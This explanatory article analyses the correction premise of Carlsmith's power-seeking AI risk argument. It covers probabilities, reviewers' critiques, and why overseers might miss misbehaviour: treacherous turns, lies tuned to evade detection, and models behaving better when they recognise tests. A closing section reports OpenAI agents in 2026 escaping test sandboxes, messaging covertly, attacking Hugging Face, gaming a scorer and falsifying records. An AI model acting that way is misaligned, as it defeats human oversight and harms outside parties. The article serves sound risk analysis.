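# The correction premise in Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI is an existential risk

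## The six-step argument and the place of correction in it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI systems destroy humanity's long-term prospects, through extinction or some other irreversible loss. One long-standing worry is that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend and gather power to reach them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) broke this worry into six claims, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to estimate a roughly 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. The fifth claim is that people fail to stop the misbehaving systems before those systems have taken power from nearly everyone.

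Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation he joined in 2018 that is now called Coefficient Giving. The report was part of "Worldview Investigations", the organisation's programme of research into the big uncertain questions behind its grants, but he presented it as his own view, not his employer's. He posted a draft online in April 2021 and asked for comments.

In a March 2022 talk for a lecture series hosted by a Harvard student group, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to above 10%. He had become more worried about the second, third, fourth and fifth claims in particular, but had not settled on new figures for them. An author's note added to the report in May 2022 records the same change. The version posted to the preprint server arXiv in June 2022 has this note at the top but keeps the April 2021 probabilities. Carlsmith had therefore already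 raised his estimate for the fifth claim above the 40% given in the report, but he never published a new figure.

*Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* condenses Carlsmith's argument to less than half its original length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume. Carlsmith later announced, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), that he was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models.

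### APS systems and practical misalignment

The argument concerns a kind of AI that Carlsmith calls an APS system, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He defines each term.

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business and military strategy.
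- **Agentic planning.** The system makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. His paradigm is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it.
- **Strategic awareness.** The models behind those plans represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Such a system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could.

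A program that does a chief executive's long-term planning might forecast earnings, devise strategies, check them against the law and delegate the work. Carlsmith points out that such a program could combine separate components, such as one that predicts earnings, one that generates plans, and one that guesses whether a panel of human judges would approve of them. The combined system can be an APS system even though none of its components is. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, is not an APS system, because it models only the game.

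Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar for APS systems. They need not match people at everything or be superintelligent. Some systems that meet the bar might pose little threat even in large numbers, and he tells readers to keep this in mind when choosing their own probabilities. The low bar also matters for correction, because weaker systems are easier to catch and stop.

Carlsmith next defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that arises from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price has failed, but it is not misaligned, because it was trying to do what its owner wanted. In the 2022 talk, Carlsmith made the same distinction between an employee who gives a bad presentation because they lack competence and one who steals the company's money in a really smart way, who is competent but trying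 to do the wrong thing.

A system is *practically* misaligned if it would seek power in unintended ways on some input that it will in fact receive. (The report's term is "practically PS-misaligned", with PS for power-seeking.) Practical alignment requires good behaviour only on the inputs the system actually receives, whereas full alignment requires it on every input that the laws of physics allow. To extend the employee example, a clerk who would empty the company's accounts if she had the password, but never gets it, is practically aligned. If she becomes treasurer and gets the password, she is practically misaligned, although her character hasn't changed. An AI system can likewise behave well throughout testing, without any deception, and then seek power after release when it first receives an input that triggers this behaviour.

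Carlsmith uses the standard idea of instrumental convergence to explain why bad objectives would lead to power-seeking in particular. Money, computing power, influence and continued existence help with almost any aim, so an agent that understands its situation will have reasons to seek them. He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, yet both teams learned to grab movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place. He grants that the environment was very simple and that it isn't clear how much planning the agents did. The real-world examples he has in mind include a system that makes backup copies of itself, breaks into other computers, misleads its overseers or resists being switched off.

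### The six premises

Each premise carries a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, which is what allows Carlsmith to multiply them. He chose 2070 as the deadline so that many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. In plain words, by 2070:

1. It will become possible, and affordable, to build APS systems. **65%**
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. **80%**
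3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that are practically aligned than to build ones that are practically misaligned but still look attractive enough to deploy. **40%**
4. Some of the deployed systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. **65%**
5. Some of this misaligned power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. **40%**
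6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. **95%**

The first number is Carlsmith's own forecast, informed by colleagues' work at Open Philanthropy. One of their models, by Ajeya Cotra, gave a probability of more than 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070. The second number rests mostly on how useful agents would be, because running a company or a research programme seems to require planning and an understanding of how the world works. The remaining 20% covers the chance that collections of narrow tools will do these jobs without together forming an agent.

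Carlsmith was least comfortable with the third premise. He expected *full* alignment to be very difficult, at least with methods like today's, where developers select for good behaviour without directly controlling or understanding the underlying objectives. But practical alignment depends on circumstances as well as objectives, and he found its difficulty much harder to judge. Training hard against visible power-seeking might help a great deal, and ordinary testing might expose many of the bad systems before release. He admitted that he had thought very little about the sixth premise, which concerns whether a future controlled by AI systems would be so bad. He stressed that he meant disempowerment that people did not choose, since deliberately sharing power with AI might turn out to be the right path.

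Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives a little over 5%, and the fifth premise alone cuts the total by more than half. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios the premises leave out, such as a system escaping from a lab that did not want to deploy it. He treats these numbers as rough. When he put low and high values into all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He gives numbers because phrases like "significant risk" make it hard to see what people disagree about.

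How people respond to AI failures already matters at the fourth premise. Carlsmith allows a 35% chance that the trillion-dollar failures never happen, partly because he expects a good number of earlier, smaller incidents, to which people may respond well. This is one of his main reasons. The fifth premise applies only if the damage has passed a trillion dollars anyway, and it concerns whether people can still contain the systems responsible.

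### Why a misaligned agent differs from a nuclear leak

Societies have a fair record of cleaning up after technologies that go wrong, but Carlsmith argues that power-seeking AI would be harder to correct because the harm it causes is active rather than passive. A crashed plane stays where it fell. Nuclear contamination is worse, since it spreads and is hard to remove, but it "isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up". A power-seeking agent would be trying, because it would have reasons to hide what it was doing, keep whatever it had gained and obstruct anyone who came to switch it off. It might also be better at planning than its opponents. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer comparisons, because selection or design has made them good at spreading, but they lack the relevant intelligence and cannot work out what their opponents will do next.

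The contrast also explains why he narrows the whole argument to power-seeking. An AI system with bad objectives can do serious harm without seeking power. He imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity to one town and leaves another dark. The system does harm using only the power it already has, and it does not try to keep that power when engineers intervene. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct failures of this kind before they reached an existential scale. His case for catastrophe therefore assumes that people can correct ordinary failures, and it requires an AI system that acts to prevent correction.

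Correction matters more in Carlsmith's argument than in earlier work because he does not assume a sudden leap in capability or a single dominant AI. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and much of the work around it focus on such a leap, often by a system that improves itself, after which one AI dominates the world. Carlsmith thinks the danger is greater if events go that way, but he wants an argument that also holds when progress is gradual and many systems of similar strength coexist. Gradual progress gives people time to see failures and react, so he has to explain why their reaction would fall short.

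### What counts as correction

Carlsmith discusses correction between his treatments of deployment and catastrophe. He uses the term for cases where an AI system starts to seek or hold power in unintended ways, and people notice and prevent it from gaining or keeping that power. The definition covers only the system's power, not its motives, so a lab that shuts such a system down has corrected it even if nobody there ever finds out what was wrong with its objectives.

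Carlsmith gives two very different examples. In the first, a lab notices that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, and shuts the system down. The lab runs the system, so noticing the problem is most of the task. In the second, a system has broken into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them. Everyone may know this has happened without knowing where the copies are, and the computers' owners may not cooperate or even know that their machines are affected. He says only that such a system "might be quite difficult to eradicate".

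On whether correction would be enough after deployed systems begin to fail, he thinks that it might well be, but that nothing guarantees it.

### Who reviewed the report

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft. On 16 December 2021, Carlsmith posted the reviews he had permission to publish, with some replies, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site (Carlsmith 2021, *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*). An academic economist who works on AI also sent a review but declined to make it public.

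The first batch of reviews came from ten people. Two were anonymous, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. The others were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda, Nate Soares, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Tarsney, Thorstad and Wallace are academic philosophers, and Thorstad co-edited the volume that accepted the shorter version. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the alignment of advanced AI. Carlsmith added a review by the forecaster Eli Lifland on 14 October 2022 and one by the philosopher Ben Levinstein on 10 July 2023.

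These reviewers were not a random sample. Carlsmith warns in the report that the people he talks to most about the subject are "heavily selected" for being worried about it, and he thanks Garfinkel and Soares in the acknowledgements for input at earlier stages. They still disagreed. In his 2022 talk Carlsmith said the extent of the disagreement disturbed him, with some people putting the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 70% or 80% and others very close to zero.

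The last reviewers were 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. The forecasting company Good Judgment recruited them, with funding from Open Philanthropy, to read the report and assign their own probabilities to its premises. They answered nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers, plus a question on whether splitting an argument into many steps distorts the overall probability. Carlsmith added their results on 18 October 2023.

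## What the fifth premise claims and what its probability does

Carlsmith's fifth premise, the correction premise, is that "some of this power-seeking will scale (in aggregate)" until it has the effect of "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity", where the tilde means "nearly". The premise's probability depends heavily on how a reader interprets a few phrases in it.

### What would make the premise true

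The word "this" refers to the high-impact failures described in premise 4, which together cause more than $1 trillion in damage. The word "some" makes the premise easier to satisfy than it may look. If engineers find and delete 95 of 100 rogue systems, the other five can still make the premise true, so a good average record of correction isn't enough to refute it.

None of those five has to take over the world alone, because "in aggregate" means that Carlsmith adds up the power of all the misaligned systems, whether or not they share goals or cooperate. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees today. They have almost no say in their own future because humans as a group hold the power, even though no single person or institution rules the world. Carlsmith thinks people could also lose out in a multipolar world, where many actors or AI systems have comparable power. He describes one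 where nearly all of the most capable APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and also control most scientific and economic growth. He calls the human position there "tenuous", however that world came about.

"Permanently" rules out a loss of control that people later reverse, however much damage it did. Carlsmith also considers cases where people can't dislodge a misaligned system, or won't accept what it would take to do so, and end up sharing power with it. Premise 5 seems to be false in these cases because people would still have some power, but he thinks their situation would probably be dire, since a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to gain more power. All six premises have a 2070 deadline, so a takeover that begins in 2065 and finishes in 2075 also makes premise 5 false. Carlsmith notes that his probabilities would be higher for later dates.

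It is less clear which outcomes count as disempowering nearly everyone. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the draft, raised this problem in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He thought this phrase needed clarifying more than any other because it names the outcome Carlsmith is trying to forecast. Extinction obviously qualifies, and so does a government of AI systems that imprisons or persecutes people, but Garfinkel wasn't sure what else does. His test case was the world of Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, in which emulations of human minds ("ems") do the work that people do now.

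Carlsmith replied on the same form that his typical scenarios are close to the extreme ones. He would add futures in which people are not persecuted but lack the resources or opportunities to pursue their aims, especially on the cosmic scales that might otherwise have been open to them. His answer about the ems depends on whether they count as human and on how far people intended to hand over power. People might trade away their power through deals that everyone agreed to at the time, though most would not have wanted the result on reflection. He calls this an edge case that could well matter in practice.

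The ambiguity affects the 40% estimate. A reader who pictures mass killing will probably choose a lower number than a reader who also counts a comfortable population with very little influence over the future. Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that the overall forecast of permanent disempowerment is clearer than the individual premises. Garfinkel, by contrast, found it hard to put a probability on permanent disempowerment because he couldn't picture the resulting world, how the AI systems would exert power in it, or how events would lead there.

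The premise clearly does not cover a small group using obedient AI systems to subjugate everyone else, because those systems would be doing what their owners wanted. Carlsmith leaves such cases out of his estimate.

### The reasons for 40%

Carlsmith defends the number briefly, starting with the gap between $1 trillion of damage and the complete disempowerment of humanity. That threshold is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which was roughly $160 billion in 2021 dollars. He puts the cost of the Chernobyl nuclear accident at about $770 billion, and he cites an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. By that estimate, the world has already lived through a disaster well above the threshold. He thinks it is far from inevitable that a trillion-dollar AI failure would lead to complete disempowerment,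 especially if AI capabilities rise slowly.

But he thinks a world that has reached the threshold is already in a dire state. All four earlier premises have come true there, so people have deployed misaligned systems and failed to stop them from doing enormous damage. He writes that the world might get its act together at that point, but that this is far from certain.

In his 2022 talk, Carlsmith called the move to full disempowerment "an extra step" and said it was one point where people might rise to the occasion. He said a listener's optimism would depend on how well they thought governments and others had handled Covid-19. In the shorter version of his argument, Carlsmith describes the same step in terms of human efforts, calling it plausible that "whatever efforts we make to contain and correct the problem will fail".

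These are good reasons to avoid a probability near 0% or 100%, but they help much less in choosing between, say, 25% and 60%. The comparison with hurricanes is also imperfect, because premise 4 is about damage while premise 5 is about power. A hurricane destroys wealth without transferring it to anyone. An AI system that stole a trillion dollars could use the money to gain more power, so the gap between that theft and total disempowerment could be much smaller than the comparison with six Katrinas suggests. But the damage might instead come from many crude systems that break things and gain little, in which case the gap would be as wide as Carlsmith says.

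### Why the step stands on its own

Take-off is the passage from one level of frontier AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. Carlsmith separates five ideas about it that people often run together:

- Take-off may be fast.
- It may be discontinuous, meaning much faster than past trends would have predicted.
- It may be concentrated, leaving one actor or AI system with far more powerful AI than anyone else.
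- There may be an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven feedback loops produce explosive growth in capability for a time.
- A particular system may improve itself again and again.

Any of these can happen without the others. For example, capabilities could rise very fast while staying in line with earlier trends and leaving no one far ahead.

The correction premise lets Carlsmith make his argument without assuming any particular kind of AI take-off. If he assumed a fast and concentrated take-off, the premise would hardly need its own probability, because one misaligned system would be far ahead of everyone before they could react. Without that assumption, people may have time to fight back, so he needs a separate claim about whether they would succeed.

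The 40% has to cover both sudden and gradual failures. In his summary of the argument on the Open Philanthropy form, Garfinkel wrote that in certain scenarios a single error could lead directly to permanent disempowerment. Such an event would pass the trillion-dollar threshold and end human control at once, leaving no time for correction. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of high-impact failures are sudden and always lead to permanent disempowerment, while the other three quarters unfold slowly and do so 20% of the time. The chance that a high-impact failure leads to disempowerment is then 25% plus 15%, or 40%.

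Readers can therefore give premise 5 a higher probability the more sudden they expect AI progress to be, and keep the rest of the argument. Carlsmith said in the talk that a catastrophe can unfold slowly, so a slow take-off lowers the probability but not to zero.

### Correction before and after the threshold

Premise 5 covers only some of what people might do to correct misaligned systems. The rest falls under premise 4, which Carlsmith gives a 35% chance of being false, partly because people may respond well to early warning shots. These are cases of misaligned power-seeking by systems weak enough for people to catch and correct. He gives two other reasons. The misaligned systems may have limited capabilities or short time horizons, which would limit the damage, and companies and governments have strong incentives to avoid mistakes on the scale of trillions of dollars.

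Successful correction can therefore count against either premise 4 or premise 5, depending on when it happens. Suppose an AI system at a bank quietly moves a few million dollars into accounts it controls. The bank notices, regulators ban the whole design, and nothing similar happens again. This response helps make premise 4 false, and premise 5 never applies. If nobody acts until rogue systems have done $2 trillion of damage, and governments then shut them all down, premise 4 is true and premise 5 is false.

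By Carlsmith's figures, out of 100 worlds in which premises 1 to 3 are all true, high-impact failures never happen in 35. In 39 they happen but stop short of permanently disempowering nearly everyone, and in the other 26 they do disempower nearly everyone. So people avoid disempowerment in 74 worlds, and in almost half of those, premise 5 never applies because there are no high-impact failures.

Not all of the 74 points come from correction, however. Carlsmith doesn't divide the 35 points among his three reasons, and weak systems or cautious companies could account for many of them. The 39 points include the uneasy outcomes described above, such as an enforced sharing of power or a takeover that is still incomplete in 2070. The numbers therefore give only an upper limit on how much he relies on correction.

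The split also makes a single figure for premise 5 hard to interpret. Suppose one reader trusts people to act on early warnings and gives premise 4 only 10%, but gives premise 5 90% because they think a world that had ignored those warnings would be close to hopeless. A second reader expects trillion-dollar failures but trusts governments to contain them, and gives premise 4 90% and premise 5 10%. Both end up with a 9% chance of disempowerment given the first three premises, against 26% for Carlsmith. The first reader's 90% applies only to worlds in which people have already failed to correct the problem early, so it does not imply pessimism about correction overall.

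### What changing the number does

These figures are calculated from the probabilities Carlsmith published in April 2021. Multiplying the probabilities of his first four premises gives a 13.5% chance of high-impact failures by 2070. Multiplying by the 40% for premise 5 gives a 5.4% chance of disempowerment, and the 95% for premise 6 brings this to a 5.1% chance of existential catastrophe. If the probability of premise 5 changes and the other five stay fixed, the chance of existential catastrophe changes as follows.

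| Probability of premise 5 | Chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 40% (Carlsmith's figure) | 5.1% |
| 60% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 12.8% |

Every ten points on premise 5 add about 1.3 points to the total. Even complete certainty that people would fail to contain a trillion-dollar failure would leave the total below 13%, about two and a half times Carlsmith's estimate, because the earlier premises have already removed most of the probability. A low enough probability for premise 5, however, can bring the total close to zero. A reader who gives it 1% gets a total of about 0.1%, so confidence in late correction is enough to make the whole risk look small.

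A reader who changed only this premise would need to raise it from 40% to about 78% for the overall estimate to pass 10%. Carlsmith's own later move above 10% involved changes to several premises at once. Raising each of premises 2 to 5 by about 18% of its value would be enough to reach 10%, and premise 5 would then be only 47%.

The table shows how much the probability of premise 5 affects the product. It is a poor guide to how new evidence about correction would change the total, because such evidence would rarely bear on premise 5 alone. Better monitoring, for instance, would help people catch small failures as well as contain large ones. If it lowered the probability of premise 5 by a quarter, to 30%, the total would fall from 5.1% to 3.9%. If it also lowered the probability of premise 4 by a quarter, to about 49%, the total would fall to 2.9%.

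When Carlsmith varied all the premises together, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. The top of that range is far above the 12.8% ceiling in the table, so reaching it depends on raising the probabilities of the other premises too. He also drew a value for each premise at random from a range. This narrowed the spread of totals, but he warns that it misses some of the correlations between premises. He adds that variation towards higher risk may be especially worrying.

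### The three-premise version

An estimate built from six steps may come out too low simply because it has six steps, an error that critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith describes one way this could happen: people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise drags the total down. As a partial check, he restated the argument in an appendix with only three premises. By 2070:

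1. APS systems will be possible and affordable (premise 1 of the longer version). **65%**
2. Practically aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (premise 3 of the longer version). **35%**
3. Deployed, practically misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. **20%**

The alignment premise drops from 40% to 35% because the short version no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems. Without that assumption, Carlsmith thinks a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. The last premise covers premises 4, 5 and 6 of the longer version. He gives it 20%, a little lower than the roughly 25% those three multiply to. The total is 4.6% for the short version and 5.1% for the long one, and he rounds both to 5%.

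Carlsmith also wrote both versions in positive terms, in case listing ways to fail was biasing his estimates. In the long positive version, he puts the chance that power-seeking stops short of disempowering nearly everyone at 60%. In the short one, he puts the chance that deployed misaligned systems do not cause a catastrophe at 80%.

The agreement between versions is weak evidence that the six-step estimate is free of bias. Carlsmith admits that the exercise probably does little to remove such biases, especially since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also points out that a shorter argument can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. The 20% covers whether people heed early warnings, whether they contain the damage after it passes $1 trillion, and whether losing power would be a catastrophe. A reader could reach the same number through optimism about any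 of these.

The reviewer Nate Soares found the short version more useful for stating his own view. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave its premises probabilities of about 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. His figure for the last premise is almost five times Carlsmith's, compared with about 1.3 times for the possibility of APS systems and 2.7 times for the difficulty of alignment. The last premise includes most of the steps that involve correction, so the two figures alone don't show whether Soares and Carlsmith disagree mainly about early warnings or about stopping a failure that has already done a trillion dollars of damage.

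## Why people might not notice, or might misread what they see

People have to notice a problem before they can correct it, but a system that can predict how its overseers will react may behave well whenever bad behaviour would get it shut down. Most of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that people would notice in time follow from this possibility.

### Why warning shots could become rarer

Carlsmith thinks weak systems are more likely to misbehave where people can catch them, because these systems are worse at predicting the consequences. If an early AI agent tried to take extra computing power while engineers were watching, the engineers would stop it and learn something about how well its training had worked. He would watch early agents for lying to people, escaping contained environments, accessing resources without permission and manipulating the channel that delivers their reward. Developers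 could also try to provoke this behaviour in settings they are confident they can control.

A more capable system could better predict which attempts to gain power its overseers would catch, so it would make fewer failed attempts even if no one had improved its objectives. Carlsmith warns that people who see fewer failures might wrongly conclude that they had fixed the earlier problems, or that those problems came from the older systems' lack of intelligence.

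The number of incidents a lab sees depends on how many attempts its systems make and what share of them it catches. Suppose the systems make 100 attempts in one year and the lab catches 20 of them. The next year it catches only two. If the systems made ten attempts that year, the lab still caught 20% and the problem has shrunk by nine-tenths. If they made 100 again, the lab missed 98 and the problem is the same size. The lab's count is two in both cases, so it needs other evidence to tell them apart.

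Warning shots could become rarer while the fault remains, but Carlsmith doesn't claim that this is inevitable. People can also get better at detecting misbehaviour, and some AI systems might help expose deception by others. The outcome depends on whether the systems' foresight improves faster than the monitoring does.

He also cites an experiment in which something similar happened without any foresight. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves, so he measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during the test and resume outside it. They didn't know they were being tested, but deleting those that failed favoured those that behaved differently during the test. Developers who remove every AI system that misbehaves in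 testing might get a similar result, even if none of the systems set out to deceive anyone.

### Training against the lies people catch

Developers who catch a system lying would naturally penalise lying in training, but they can only penalise the lies they detect. Carlsmith worries that the system may learn to avoid detectable lies while remaining willing to tell undetectable ones, and that the training may even teach it which lies its developers can detect. He compares such fixes to band-aids because they correct the observed behaviour without changing the objectives behind it.

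Suppose a company fines its sales staff for false claims in emails, and the emails soon become accurate. A manager who reads only the emails can't tell whether the staff have become honest or now make the false claims by telephone.

Early success at catching deception may also be a poor predictor of later success. Carlsmith expects rudimentary systems to tell lies that are as easy to spot as a child's, but he thinks that catching lies from "adults much smarter and more strategically sophisticated than yourself" is a different task. A deceptive system would also have reason to convince people that they had solved the problem of deception.

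*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes an experiment relevant to this worry, run by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers trained models to reason about written rules against covert behaviour before acting, then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. For OpenAI's o3 model, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%.

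However, the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the situation as a test. The researchers found that this recognition reduced covert behaviour, and that models misbehaved more when they did not think they were being tested. They therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models spotting the tests. This partly supports Carlsmith, because it shows that good results in testing can overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere. It doesn't show that the models behaved well in order to get released, which is the case he fears most.

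### Systems that behave well for years

Testing before release is only the first chance to notice a problem. Carlsmith thinks failures during training and testing are preferable to failures after deployment, because developers normally have more control over a system before it is deployed. But a system with long-term objectives might behave well during testing and long after its release.

A power-seeking AI system could have a practical reason to cooperate for now. Suppose it judges that an open attempt to gain power has a 5% chance of success today and will have a 50% chance in five years. If the attempt fails, people will shut the system down. As long as it expects to be running in five years with the same objectives, it does better by waiting. Bostrom calls the moment when such a system stops cooperating a "treacherous turn".

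Carlsmith gives the example of a misaligned system that cooperates until other misaligned systems have disrupted civilisation, at which point cooperating is no longer its better option. Failures would then tend to happen together. Systems with years of good conduct could start to misbehave while people were dealing with another emergency, perhaps one they were relying on those systems to help with.

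But the story requires a system that cares enough about the future to want to be deployed, stands to gain enough from deployment, and deceives people without being detected. Carlsmith calls this kind of deception "a fairly specific behavior" and is unsure how common it will be, especially since people will probably be looking for it.

A system can also hide an objective more easily than it can hide what the objective requires. Carlsmith expects governments, companies, labs, banks and the operators of large computing clusters to use many kinds of monitoring. A system might avoid some of it by impersonating people or working through a shell company. But some routes to power, such as manufacturing or developing new technology, can require a lot of infrastructure that people would probably notice. A system that only waits leaves little for people to find, but it gains only the influence they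 choose to give it.

### How short the open phase could be

If systems misbehave openly for many years before they learn to hide it, people will have a long time to study the problem. Carlsmith says this open phase might be very short, or might not happen at all. Understanding the benefits of power may be closely related to understanding the consequences of getting caught seeking it. For example, an agent that understands why more computing power would help it may also understand that engineers shut down agents that take it without permission.

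The open phase might not start early, either. The most worrying warning shot would be a system that acts aligned in testing while planning to seek power once deployed. Carlsmith notes that this requires a fairly sophisticated system, with some model of itself, of people, and of the difference between testing and deployment. He doesn't count false statements by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a warning of this kind. Systems before a certain point are therefore too simple to make such a plan, and those soon after it may be too capable to reveal one by accident.

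This could happen even if AI capabilities in general improved slowly. Carlsmith says it could happen "in principle" and gives it no separate probability.

### Garfinkel's argument that people would notice

Ben Garfinkel, who later reviewed Carlsmith's draft, gave the opposing view in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The organisation released it in 2020, and Garfinkel said he had recorded it about a year earlier. Carlsmith quotes the interview in a footnote as an example of the view he finds too optimistic.

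Garfinkel assumes that AI progress will be quite gradual. If AI systems tend to develop goals that diverge from what people want, he argues, there should be some sign of this in weaker systems, "well before the point where it's catastrophic". People would then presumably stop building systems that kept failing in the same horrible and confusing way, and they would have time to work on solutions. He acknowledged that there were no examples so far.

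Carlsmith accepts much of this, and expects "a good number of warning shots" before any really high-impact failure. Garfinkel infers that if capabilities grow gradually, the evidence of a problem will too. Carlsmith thinks the evidence could instead shrink as capabilities grow, because more capable systems are better at avoiding detection.

Garfinkel's argument also assumes that people who see a sign will understand it. That was hard to check in 2020, when there were no incidents to study, but there are now several.

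### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, in environments meant to be isolated from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions. They exchanged unauthorised messages through an internal service that OpenAI had provided for downloading software, and they exploited security flaws to reach the internet.

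The first message on such a board dates from 12 May, during an earlier training run. People saw signs of trouble several times after that. The 27 June entry in the table comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarised OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The people who led the July response did not know about the board |
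| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff, after an automatic alert | Agents using the message board to move through the network | Decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | OpenAI's security team, after an outage | Heavy agent activity that had brought down the shared service | Removed exposed credentials, later rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its own systems | Disclosed it publicly |
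| 19–20 July | OpenAI, after another automatic alert | Unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests, then traced the attack to its own agents |

OpenAI took almost ten weeks from the first message to discover that its agents had attacked another company. Hugging Face, which had none of OpenAI's access to the agents, disclosed the intrusion within five days of its start. Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, cites OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, which said that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked.

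Garfinkel was right that people would see early signs. OpenAI's staff had seen the message board more than a month before the attack. But the team that saw the board in May, the staff who judged the June alert and the leaders who handled the July outage each saw only some of the signs, and nobody put them together. OpenAI admits that it did not yet understand what the board and the internet access implied for containment and alignment. It has since said that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

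The repair that followed the July outage closely matches what Carlsmith calls a band-aid. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board but did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for ways to communicate. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later.

The case also goes against Carlsmith's assumption that monitoring will be heavier during training and testing than after release. OpenAI ran these tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concluded that the company's system-level production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had the means to notice the incident but did not use them in these tests. That would be more encouraging than a failure of the guardrails,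 since extending existing monitoring to internal tests is easier than inventing a new kind. But OpenAI made this claim about its own guardrails, after it knew what to look for.

OpenAI also searched its old records for earlier signs. It found that agents in a training run that contributed to the main model involved had increasingly probed the limits of their environment and communicated with each other without authorisation. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for succeeding by unintended methods. This evidence was in OpenAI's records before the attack, but the company found the trends only when it searched with monitoring tools it had improved in response to the attack.

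### What the agents were hiding, and from whom

Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

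The agents' motives were narrow. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

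Some agents tried to conceal what they had done. At least 20% of those in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. When agents explained the tampering in their reasoning, they always wanted to deceive the scorer and never mentioned deceiving people.

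Carlsmith suggests that the wish for power and the skill to hide it might arrive together. The same agents that sought access and credentials were also learning to falsify records, so the two did appear close together. But the agents were poor at predicting what anyone would check. They believed the scorer would examine how they had reached their answers, but according to OpenAI it did not. Some kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer they needed, with no effect on their scores. An agent that misjudges a simple grader this badly cannot yet judge when it is safe to seek power, as Carlsmith's most worrying systems would.

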